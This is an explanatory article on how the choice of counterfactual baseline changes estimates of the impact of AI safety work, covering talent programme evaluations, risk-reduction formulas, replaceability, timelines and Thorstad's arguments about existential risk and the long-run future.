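# How the choice of counterfactual baseline changes estimates of the impact of AI safety interventions

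## What is a counterfactual baseline?

A counterfactual baseline is what someone assumes would have happened without an intervention. Anyone who claims that a research grant, a company policy or a law has made artificial intelligence (AI) safer is comparing the actual world with such a baseline, whether or not they describe it. The impact they report is the difference between the two, so it changes when the baseline changes. Informed people disagree widely about what would happen with AI by default, so the same project can look very valuable to one of them and nearly worthless to another.

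Suppose a fellowship trains people to do research on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. One of the fellows finishes, applies to a research organisation and gets the job. The fellowship's staff will probably report this as a success, but they cannot see what the fellow and the employer would have done without the fellowship. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) uses a similar case to ask whether the fellow would have got the job anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If the answer to either question is yes, the field has not grown, even though the fellow got the job.

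Thomas-Walters audited 17 such programmes and found that none had published a comparison group, although all of them reject most applicants and keep those applicants' scores and contact details. Programmes that discuss the counterfactual ask participants for their opinion of it. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, surveyed its alumni in 2024. Of the 46% who replied, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a motivated person may still lack a mentor.

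In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers faster. If a fellow would otherwise have found the same job a year later, the fellowship had no effect on whether they work in AI safety in 2030, but it added a year to their time spent on safety research. Anyone claiming impact therefore needs to state the outcome they are measuring as well as the baseline.

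### The definition

Statisticians have a compact way of writing this down, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out on the basis of earlier work by Donald Rubin. Call the person or thing under study u, the intervention t and the alternative c. Let Y(u, t) be the outcome if u receives the intervention, and Y(u, c) the outcome if u receives the alternative. The effect of t on u, relative to c, is then

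Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

This difference is the counterfactual impact. The counterfactual baseline is the world under c, which supplies the second term. The fellow either attended the fellowship or did not, so nobody can observe both terms for the same person. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

Imbens and Rubin point out in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences* that an effect is a difference between two outcomes for the same unit at the same moment. Comparing the fellow's career before and after the programme therefore does not show what would have happened without it. A year after the programme, the fellow is a year older and the job market has changed, and both would have happened anyway.

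Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit would have behaved as it did on an earlier occasion, which is how people know that flicking a switch turned on the light. The other is to study many units, give some t and others c, and compare the averages. Nobody can fully test the assumptions behind either method, but the second is at least feasible for a fellowship, because its staff could follow up with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

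We can't observe a baseline for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects, because there is only one world and no earlier run of it to compare. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) therefore classed randomised trials of existential risk reduction as impossible, though trials of intermediate results, such as whether a law passes, are somewhat more feasible. Anyone estimating how far a project has lowered existential risk has to judge what the risk would have been without it.

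"Without the intervention" rarely describes a single alternative. Imbens and Rubin give the example of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. If she hadn't gone, she might have joined the military or an artists' colony. MATS asked the scholars of its 2023–24 winter programme what they would have done without it, and let them choose more than one answer. Independent research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) without a mentor drew 24%, and a job at a technology company outside alignment drew 21%. For a scholar who would have done alignment research anyway, the programme adds guidance and contacts. For one who would have gone to the technology company, it may add an alignment researcher.

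Holton and Yagudin ran into this difficulty when they assessed AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers, at its organisers' request. They traced 101 participants and found that 21 (20.8%) had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. If none of the 21 would have done so otherwise, all of them count towards the camp's impact. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or related fields left 8 (7.9%). The lowest estimate, 1.6%, counts only the 4 survey respondents who called the camp pivotal and assumes that it was pivotal for none of the roughly 90% of all participants who did not reply. That assumption concerns missing data as much as the counterfactual. Still, the highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, even though there is no dispute about who attended and who published.

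### Where the comparisons arise

Cost-effectiveness analysis relates the impact of a project to its cost. Holton and Yagudin used a conversion rate of 5–10% and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants to estimate a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Funders use such figures to choose between projects. A mistaken baseline makes these figures wrong because it changes how many new researchers are attributed to the project.

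A safety framework is a company's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic revised the policy substantially in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Companies need a baseline to decide how dangerous a model is compared with what people can already do, and outsiders need a different one to judge whether the policy has made anyone safer.

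Compute governance means steering AI through compute, the computing power developers need to train and run their systems. Governments can restrict exports of advanced chips, cap the compute for a single model, or order a pause. Advocates usually describe the benefit as chips denied or time gained. To estimate either, an analyst has to assume how many chips the target country would have bought or made without the policy, or when a given capability would have arrived.

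### Four things called a baseline

People in this field use "baseline" for at least four different comparison points, and they do not always say which they mean. An invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose 1,000 people worked on AI safety at the end of 2024, the number had been growing by 100 a year, and a new fellowship opened in January 2025. At the end of 2026, the field has 1,260 people.

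| Comparison point | People at the end of 2026 | Apparent gain from the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo frozen at the end of 2024 | 1,000 | 260 |
| Past trend carried forward | 1,200 | 60 |
| World without the fellowship, where news about AI draws in extra people anyway | 1,240 | 20 |
| Benchmark programme: the same money spent on research grants | 1,270 | −10 |

Only the 20 is counterfactual impact. The other figures may be worth knowing, but they answer other questions.

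OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a frozen status quo to define one of its danger thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Since the date is fixed, the standard does not loosen as AI tools spread. But the comparison does not show what would change if OpenAI withheld the model, because novices today have more to draw on than the tools of 2021.

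A trend baseline assumes that the past rate of change would have continued, whereas a frozen status quo assumes that the level would have stayed the same. OpenAI partly defines its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement by comparison with a past rate. AI would have to produce a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic (2026) has similarly explained its threshold for automated research in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress. The past rate is a good guide to the counterfactual only if nothing else would have changed it. In the invented example, the news changed it, so if we used the trend as the baseline, we would credit the fellowship with 40 people whom the news brought in.

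One commenter under the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* argued that even without an AI safety movement, companies would have paid for interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, because customers do not want a black box. This is weak evidence because the commenter offers a motive but no data. Still, it is the right kind of claim for a counterfactual baseline, since it describes what particular actors would have done without the movement and why.

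A benchmark programme is another use of the same money. Holton and Yagudin's "Counterfactual analysis" section compares creating a new researcher for about $40,000 with supporting an existing one for a year at about $80,000. Some cost-effectiveness models use the term "baseline" programme for a benchmark. These labels are unfortunate because a project can do good and still be a poor use of money, like the fellowship in the table.

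### What a default trajectory must specify

A baseline covering a few months may be little more than a number, but over years it becomes a default trajectory, an account of how AI capabilities, risk and policy would develop without the intervention. Regulators have long had to write such accounts. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the US government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, with a proposed revision. Both versions encourage agencies to forecast the world without the regulation, accounting for changes in the market, outside factors, other regulations and how far people comply with existing ones. The White House budget office reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, adds that agencies should include likely responses to other recent or proposed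 rules and consider several baselines where the future is uncertain.

For AI, the pace of the technology probably matters most. A research programme that needs six years achieves little against a danger that arrives in three. Estimates of pace also affect how much evidence people think they have time to collect. When another commenter suggested that MATS admit one cohort partly by lottery, to measure its effect, Kidd objected that there may be only a few years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that every cohort counts. Someone who expects it in 2045 would see little harm in the lottery.

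The analyst must also say what other actors would do. If one company holds back a dangerous model, the benefit depends on whether a competitor would release something similar, and how soon. Reactions to the intervention belong to the world with the intervention, not to the baseline, but predicting them requires a view of the same actors' aims and options, and that view also shapes the baseline. These reactions can reverse the sign of an effect. NunoSempere raises the possibility that people worried about AI drew less scrupulous actors' attention to how powerful it could become, and so encouraged investment in it.

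Finally, some safety work would happen even without the intervention. Several leading developers plan to hand much of alignment research to AI systems. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that anyone who discounts other work because AIs will be able to do it later should discount today's alignment research for the same reason. The argument is sound, but the discount should be smaller for work that has to be finished before those AIs can be trusted.

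OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires of the company. Keeping a policy of this kind in 2026 is therefore no longer purely voluntary, and the decision to do so has less counterfactual impact than it once had. Yet GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI regulation, including California's. An analyst estimating what the original 2023 frameworks achieved cannot simply assume that the laws would have existed without them.

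### Marginal and average effects

Results also depend on how much the analyst removes from the world. Take away the whole field of AI safety, estimate the difference, divide it by the number of people in the field, and the result is the average effect per person. Take away one researcher and leave the rest in place, and the difference is that researcher's marginal effect. (Holland's "average causal effect" is something else, the mean of the individual effects across a population.)

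NunoSempere guesses that the AI safety community has so far reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, and that it consists of 300 to 10,000 people who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. This gives an average cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of risk reduced. The top of that range is about 700 times the bottom. The guess about risk reduction alone spans a factor of 200, and it depends on a comparison with a world that has no AI safety community.

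NunoSempere prefers this top-down method because the effect of a single researcher is too small to picture. But valuing a newcomer at a proportional share of the total assumes that the next person will add as much as the average earlier one, which may be wrong. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek suggesting that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers, while about 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If that is roughly right, one more junior researcher will add less than the average and one more mentor considerably more.

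The marginal and total effects can also differ within a single programme. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission threshold measures the effect on the marginal participant. If most of a fellowship's value comes from a few exceptional people who would be admitted at any threshold, this comparison could find almost no effect even though the programme as a whole has a large one. A funder needs the marginal effect to decide whether to add ten places, and the total effect to decide whether to close the programme.

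## How does the baseline enter the calculation of impact?

The fellowship example counted people, so one subtraction gave the impact. Funders often want to know how much a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe, which is harder to work out. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers, two of which describe the world without the project.

### The formula

Suppose a team plans to develop a method for detecting when an AI system is lying. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody develops the method, and let f be the relative risk reduction, which is the share of that risk the method would remove. Using the method would lower the risk from p to p(1 − f), so the absolute risk reduction is f × p. If p is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls by two percentage points, to 18%.

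Someone else might develop the method if the team does not. Call the probability of this q, the replaceability of the work. Without the team, the risk is p(1 − f) with probability q and p with probability 1 − q, which averages out at p(1 − qf). With the team, it is p(1 − f). The team therefore reduces the risk by

p(1 − qf) − p(1 − f) = f × p × (1 − q).

The baseline risk is p(1 − qf) rather than p, because the baseline includes whatever other people would have done. For a single small project the two are almost equal, and p can stand for both. For a whole field the gap can be large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything on reducing it. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% has presumably allowed for the safety work they expect. If they expect that work to halve the risk, the number to enter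 in Jones's model is 20%.

This example holds f at 0.1%, an invented figure, and varies the two baseline inputs. The table shows the absolute risk reduction in chances per million.

| Baseline risk (p) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 250 | 50 |

The largest result is 250 times the smallest, although the project is the same in every cell. The baseline risk accounts for a factor of 50 and replaceability for a factor of 5. Jones notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. At that price the project is worth $10 to each American if the reduction is 1 in a million, and $2,500 if it is 250 in a million. (This ignores future generations, whose value depends partly on the risks they will face in turn.)

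The result is most sensitive to q when q is high. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the result by a tenth, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 halves it, because the chance that nobody else would have done the work drops from 10% to 5%. But few people can tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance by judgement, and "someone would almost certainly have done it" could describe either.

Multiplying by 1 − q also assumes that the people who would otherwise have done the work now contribute nothing. *Superintelligence 29*, a guide for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes replaceability as a complicated rearrangement of who works on what, and when. If the team develops the detection method, the researchers who would have done it can work on something else. Suppose q is 0.9 and their next project is half as valuable. The team's impact is then (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) × f × p = 0.55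 × f × p, more than five times the 0.1 × f × p that the formula gives. By the same reasoning, the team's impact is lower if its own members would otherwise have done useful work elsewhere.

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1% chance of existential catastrophe would make AI the most important existential risk, so estimating p more precisely within the range from 1% to 99% would change priorities little. This is largely right for ranking projects. If two projects address the same risk, p appears in both products and cancels, so their ranking depends only on f and q. But p does not cancel when a funder compares a safety project with malaria treatment, or when someone claims to have reduced the risk by a particular amount.

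### Does the same work remove the same share of any risk?

Every cell in the table is based on the assumption that the method removes 0.1% of the risk, whether that risk is 1% or 50%. Jones similarly assumes that a given amount of spending removes the same share of the risk, however large the risk was to begin with.

Doctors face a similar problem when they know how well a drug works in moderately ill patients and want to predict its effect on others. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) explain in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that medicine generally assumes a drug reduces risk by the same proportion in all patients, so those at highest risk gain most. They derive an alternative in which the drug multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by a constant. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a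 50% risk means odds of 1 and a 95% risk means odds of 19.

At a baseline risk of 95%, a safety intervention that multiplies the odds of disaster by 0.9 lowers them from 19 to 17.1. The risk falls by about half a percentage point, to about 94.5%. If the intervention removed a tenth of the risk instead, the risk would fall by 9.5 points.

In at least one economic model of AI, both the absolute and the relative reduction in risk vary with the baseline. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between customers, safety research and research on stronger AI. Moving some compute from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, the same kind of policy cuts it to 14%. The lower baseline gives a smaller absolute reduction (11 percentage points against 24) but a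 larger relative one (44% against 32%).

Safety knowledge in Gan's model scales down the hazard, which is the probability each month that a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's percentages imply that the policy removes about 48% of H at both baselines. But when the hazard is high, a world that escapes catastrophe in one month may well suffer it in a later one, so halving H cuts the risk by less than half. Gan built the scenario from judgements about risk, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate what safety research would achieve.

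The next table compares the three assumptions. In each column, the intervention multiplies a quantity by 0.9, and the entries show the resulting gains in percentage points.

| Baseline risk | Risk × 0.9 | Total hazard × 0.9 | Odds × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The columns nearly agree at low risks. Statisticians know this pattern from medical trials. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* notes that odds ratios and risk ratios are about the same when the risks are below roughly 10%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can therefore ignore the choice of model, but for someone who thinks it is 95% likely, the choice changes the answer by a factor of 18.

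Under the odds model, safety work matters most when the baseline risk is near 50%. To see why this might be true, suppose that avoiding catastrophe takes a certain amount of good research, and nobody knows how much. One more project makes the difference only if the research would fall just short without it. If the baseline risk is 1%, the world will probably do more than enough research anyway, and if it is 99%, the world will probably fall too far short for one project to make up the difference. The research is most likely to fall just short when the risk is somewhere in between.

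For small effects, the odds model reduces risk by about f × p × (1 − p), where f is now the fractional cut in the odds. The reduction is largest at p = 50% and is the same at 10% as at 90%. An optimist at 10% and a pessimist at 90% who agree about f and q should therefore value the same small project about equally. With a constant relative reduction, the pessimist would value it nine times as highly. In the worked example, switching to the odds model lowers the largest result from 250 to 125 in a million. At a baseline risk of 95%, with q at 0.5, it lowers the result from 475 to 24 in a million.

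Nobody has data that would settle which column fits AI. Wang and colleagues warn that their result depends strongly on the model they chose, and that doctors need better data on high-risk patients. Still, an analyst can consider how the intervention works. A shutdown device that stopped one in ten AI catastrophes, whatever their cause, would remove a tenth of the risk at any baseline, provided no second catastrophe followed. A fix for one of several dangers is different, because at a baseline risk of 95% the other dangers will probably cause a catastrophe even if the fix works. Most safety research looks more like the fix, so a constant f probably exaggerates its value in very dangerous worlds.

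The baseline can determine whether a project does more good than harm. Wang and colleagues model a drug that also causes harm by a separate route, and find that patients at low baseline risk end up worse off. The same could be true of safety research that helps companies build more powerful AI. Suppose the detection method removes 0.1% of the existing risk but adds 20 in a million by speeding up development. If p is 1%, it removes 10 in a million and adds 20, so total risk rises. If p is 50%, it removes 500 in a million and adds 20, so total risk falls. Two people who agree about the method's effects could therefore disagree about whether anyone should develop it, because they assume different values of p.

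### Work that is only brought forward

The formula treats replacement as all or nothing, but often other people would have done the same work later. *Superintelligence 29* summarises Bostrom's suggestion that we think of a discovery as making information available earlier. An earlier answer is not worth much for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it may be worth a great deal for AI safety if people need the answer before they would otherwise have had it.

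Suppose the team finishes its detection method today, and another group would certainly have finished the same method in six months. The head start helps only if the critical moment, when the method could prevent a catastrophe, falls within those six months. If the critical moment has a constant hazard rate of λ a year, the probability that it falls within the next t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

For six months, this probability is about 9.5% at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and 2.5% at a rate of 0.05. It replaces 1 − q in the formula. If f is 0.1% and p is 10%, the team reduces the risk by 9.5 in a million at the higher rate and by 2.5 in a million at the lower.

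Informed people hold views close to both rates. Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.045 a year. "Transformative" here means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. The essay also reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With four years to go, that median implies a hazard rate of about 0.17 a year. A six-month head start would then have a 2.2% chance of mattering on the first forecast and an 8.3% chance on Kokotajlo's. The two forecasts concern slightly different events, but the comparison shows that timelines, the dates by which people expect powerful AI, are part of the baseline.

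A constant hazard rate is a simplification. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that such AI is more than 25 years away, whereas a constant rate of 0.17 would leave only about 1%. The calculation also changes if the team's result is years away. Suppose the other group would finish in ten years and the team in nine and a half. The head start then matters only if the critical moment falls in the six months between those dates, and a higher rate makes it more likely that the moment comes before the team finishes. The chance that it falls in those six months is 1.4% at a rate of 0.2 a year and 1.5% at 0.05. So expecting AI early raises the value of speeding up work that is nearly finished, but not of speeding up work that is ten years away.

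Early AI lowers the value of slow work that nobody else would do. Forethought gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its value. At a constant rate of 0.17 a year, it would keep about 42%. Forethought adds that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which raises the value of direct work today and sometimes outweighs the chance of finishing too late. In the formula, q may be lower for work that starts now.

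In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord finds that some kinds of work are worth more when done early and others when done late. He recommends doing more early work on setting the field's direction, improving its abilities and helping it grow. A project that mainly helps others do better work can therefore gain more from a head start than the six-month calculation estimates, because the work that builds on it can also happen sooner.

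In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if these are relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later. If AI comes late, later researchers can still do much of the work. An early-AI scenario can therefore have both a low probability and a low q, and an analyst who uses one average q for all scenarios will miss that low q.

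### Inputs that move together

Cotton-Barratt's point applies more widely, because p, q, f and the date all depend on the same events. If AI becomes visibly more dangerous, more people will work on safety and any particular project will become more replaceable, so high values of p will tend to come with high values of q.

In the worked example, suppose an analyst thinks that p is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and that q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Varying them independently gives reductions of 1, 5, 50 and 250 in a million, with an average of 76.5. But if a 50% risk would attract enough effort to raise q to 0.9, and a 1% risk would leave it at 0.5, the analyst should exclude the combinations that give 1 and 250. The remaining results, 5 and 50, average 27.5, and the spread shrinks from 250-fold to tenfold.

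The correlation could also run the other way. Perhaps the risk is high because hardly anyone is working on it, so that p = 50% goes with q = 0.5. Then the possible results are 1 and 250, and the average is 125.5, more than four times the average when danger attracts effort. The general rule is

average of p(1 − q) = average of p × average of (1 − q) + covariance,

where the covariance measures whether p and 1 − q tend to rise together. Anyone who varies the inputs independently has set it to zero, often without noticing.

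By Jones's figures, the optimal share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk rises from 8.3% at a baseline risk of 0.5% to 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. That spending would leave about 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20 percentage points of removable risk, and the effect of a little more spending is proportional to what is left. A fourfold increase in the baseline risk therefore makes the next dollar only about 40% more effective if society spends the optimal amount, but four times as effective if spending doesn't change. Governments spend far less than these amounts, so the true multiple is probably closer to four.

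Crowding also lowers f. Some analysts assume that every doubling of total research effort removes a fixed share of the risk, say 5%. One extra researcher then removes about 0.007% of the risk in a field of 1,000 people, but about 0.0007% in a field of 10,000. An analyst who raises p because AI looks more alarming, but leaves f and q unchanged, assumes that the greater apparent risk has not led anyone else to work on the problem.

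Even when an estimate is averaged over many simulated baselines, it can still depend on how the baseline risk is correlated with the effectiveness of spending. Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the baseline risk, the removable share and the effectiveness of spending each from its own distribution, with no stated correlation between them. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, and in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, mainly where a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. But AI might be dangerous because its goals are hard to control, in which case a high risk would tend to come with ineffective spending. Fewer runs would then combine a high risk with effective spending, and the average could be quite different.

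Dependence between layers of protection can distort the estimate of p before anyone multiplies it by f. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses models in which several such layers stand between AI and a catastrophe. If the layers are not independent, four of them may protect only as well as two independent ones. If each layer fails 20% of the time, four independent layers would all fail 0.16% of the time, but two would both fail 4% of the time, 25 times as often.

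An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by describing a few scenarios and choosing the inputs for each one together. In one scenario, an early accident might lead frightened governments to fund a lot of safety research, so that p is high, q is high and f is low. In another, AI might advance quickly and quietly, leaving p high but q low because nobody else has time to act. The analyst can then calculate the impact in each scenario and weight it by that scenario's probability.

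## How does the assumed long-run future change the value of reducing risk now?

Suppose a project lowers the risk of existential catastrophe this century by 0.2 percentage points. How much good this does depends on the future humanity would have if it survived. The project does far more good if humanity would then be safe for a million years than if another catastrophe would probably end it within a few centuries. The baseline therefore has to include a default trajectory for the centuries after this one, which nobody can observe either.

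The assumed long-run future matters a great deal to longtermists, who hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future, but someone who counts only the people alive today can mostly ignore it.

### When the risk never changes

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of the long-run future, which David Thorstad, another philosopher, analysed in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

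v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Those who survive have this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is

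(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

A 1% cut in the risk is worth 0.01 centuries whether r is 20% or 0.2%, because r cancels out. At 20%, the project is a hundred times as likely to prevent extinction, as the formula for a single century implies, but the future it saves is worth a hundredth as much.

If the project instead removes a fixed amount a from the risk, the gain is a × v/r, which falls as r rises. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries at a risk of 20% and 0.5 centuries at 0.2%.

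### When the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to fall. Carl Sagan called such a dangerous passage in a civilisation's history the "time of perils". In the shortest version, the risk is r this century and a much lower s in every century after it. Survival is then worth v/s, and the gain is

f × r × v/s.

If f = 1%, r = 20% and s = 0.01%, the project raises the chance of survival by 1% of 20%, or 0.2 percentage points. Survival is worth 1/0.0001 = 10,000 centuries, so the gain is 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 centuries. If the risk instead stays at 20% every century, survival is worth 1/0.2 = 5 centuries and the gain is 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 centuries. The project reduces this century's risk by the same amount in both cases, but it is worth 2,000 times as much in the first.

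If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, survivors of this one still have to get through the rest, and the gain becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

Here is what the formula gives for the same project, in centuries of value.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.20 | 2.0 | 20 |
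| 2 centuries | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 0.09 | 0.83 | 8.2 |
| 10 centuries | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 50 centuries | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In Thorstad's analogy, someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and can expect a long and happy life if they survive, should spend a lot to reduce that risk. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

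The factor of 2,000 arises only if the analyst counts thousands of centuries. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) built a tool for comparing charitable projects that by default stops counting after a thousand years. With that cutoff, the project in the example is worth about 0.020 centuries if the danger passes and 0.009 if it does not, so the two baselines differ by a factor of just over two. When users allow a longer future, the results depend mainly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. They also become so unstable that, even with 150,000 simulations, the average can be positive on one run and negative on the next.

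### Thorstad's argument

People who put existential risk this century at around 20% often add that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the high estimate undermines the claim about value. He starts from four premises:

1. Every century of survival is equally valuable.
2. The risk is the same in every century.
3. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it.
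4. Work done today reduces the risk only in this century.

So even eliminating this century's risk would gain at most v, the value of one extra century. Thorstad then relaxes some of the premises to see whether a pessimist can avoid this conclusion.

A 1% relative cut in this century's risk is worth more if each century is better than the last. If the risk is 20% per century, the cut is worth 0.05 centuries like the present one when value grows in proportion to time, and 0.45 when value grows as the square of time. Growth adds far more to the value of the cut when the risk is lower. At 0.2% per century, the same relative cut is worth 5 centuries under proportional growth and 4,995 under squared growth.

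Work today that lowers the risk in every future century also adds less value than one might expect. At a starting risk of 20%, permanently cutting the risk by 90% is worth 45 centuries, which is a lot, but few people would claim that a present-day project could achieve such a cut. Thorstad concludes that pessimists need a short time of perils followed by very low risk.

The argument is valid, but "pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk" is easy to misread. The gain, f × r × v/s, doubles if this century's risk (r) doubles and halves if the later risk (s) doubles. So a high estimate of this century's risk counts against reducing it only if it is also a reason to expect high risk later.

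Thorstad thinks it may well be such a reason. Pessimists say that risk is high because people have invented dangerous technologies, and future technologies will be even more powerful. Thorstad examines three arguments that risk will nevertheless fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or reduce the risk many times over. Greater unity, for example, would make governments care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. He calculates that for a country with 5% of the world's population, this would make the problem at most twenty times as important to its government. The calculation is a poor guide to how far the risk would fall, because the fall need not be proportional to the rise in concern. If unity ended an arms race, it might remove most of the danger.

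In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally will move workers into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two doubts. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Second, societies don't allocate resources optimally, and pessimists themselves usually complain that societies spend too little on safety.

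Settling space would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, and total existential risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a Martian colony would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage its risks. He reasonably says that the question is too difficult to address in a paper, but this is probably the most important argument for pessimists who are mainly worried about AI, because it would explain why the danger is both high and brief. *AGI and Lock-In*, a report summarised in What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials*, argues that artificial general intelligence would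 make it technologically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue fixed values for millions of years. This shows at most that very low risk is possible. The values might also be bad, in which case the later centuries would be safe but worth little.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad by quoting Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving a full billion years. In the worked example, a person who gives a 10% chance to the one-century time of perils and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% should value the project at 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 2 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the time of perils, although it is the less likely baseline. It contributes most of the value unless its probability is below about 1 in 2,000. Thorstad's objections are reasonable,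 but they don't justify that much confidence that risk will stay high.

The same post points out that even a constant risk may be low, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. This reply is weaker because a lower constant risk makes a fixed absolute reduction more valuable but leaves the value of a 1% relative cut this century at 0.01 centuries.

### Three mistakes, or three baselines?

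In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds the same problem and two others in published estimates.

Thorstad begins with Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, or 10^16 lives, and multiplies that by the reduction in risk, 10^−8. Thorstad objects that this treats the total risk over all ten million centuries as if we could change it directly. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be no more than about 2 in a million. People today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

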